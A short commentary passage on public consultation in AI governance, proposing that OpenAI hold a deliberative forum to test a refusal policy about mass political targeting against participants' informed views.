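According to a survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people in the mostly rich countries of the OECD think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. An organisation that invites people to a forum on AI tests could tell them beforehand which decisions are still open and which it has already made.

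OpenAI could also invite some of its 1,000 participants to a deliberative forum afterwards, present its fear of mass political targeting, let outside experts dispute it, and ask the participants to vote again. If most changed their minds, the refusal would rest on more than the company's own judgement. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to explain why it still disagreed with people who had heard its best argument.
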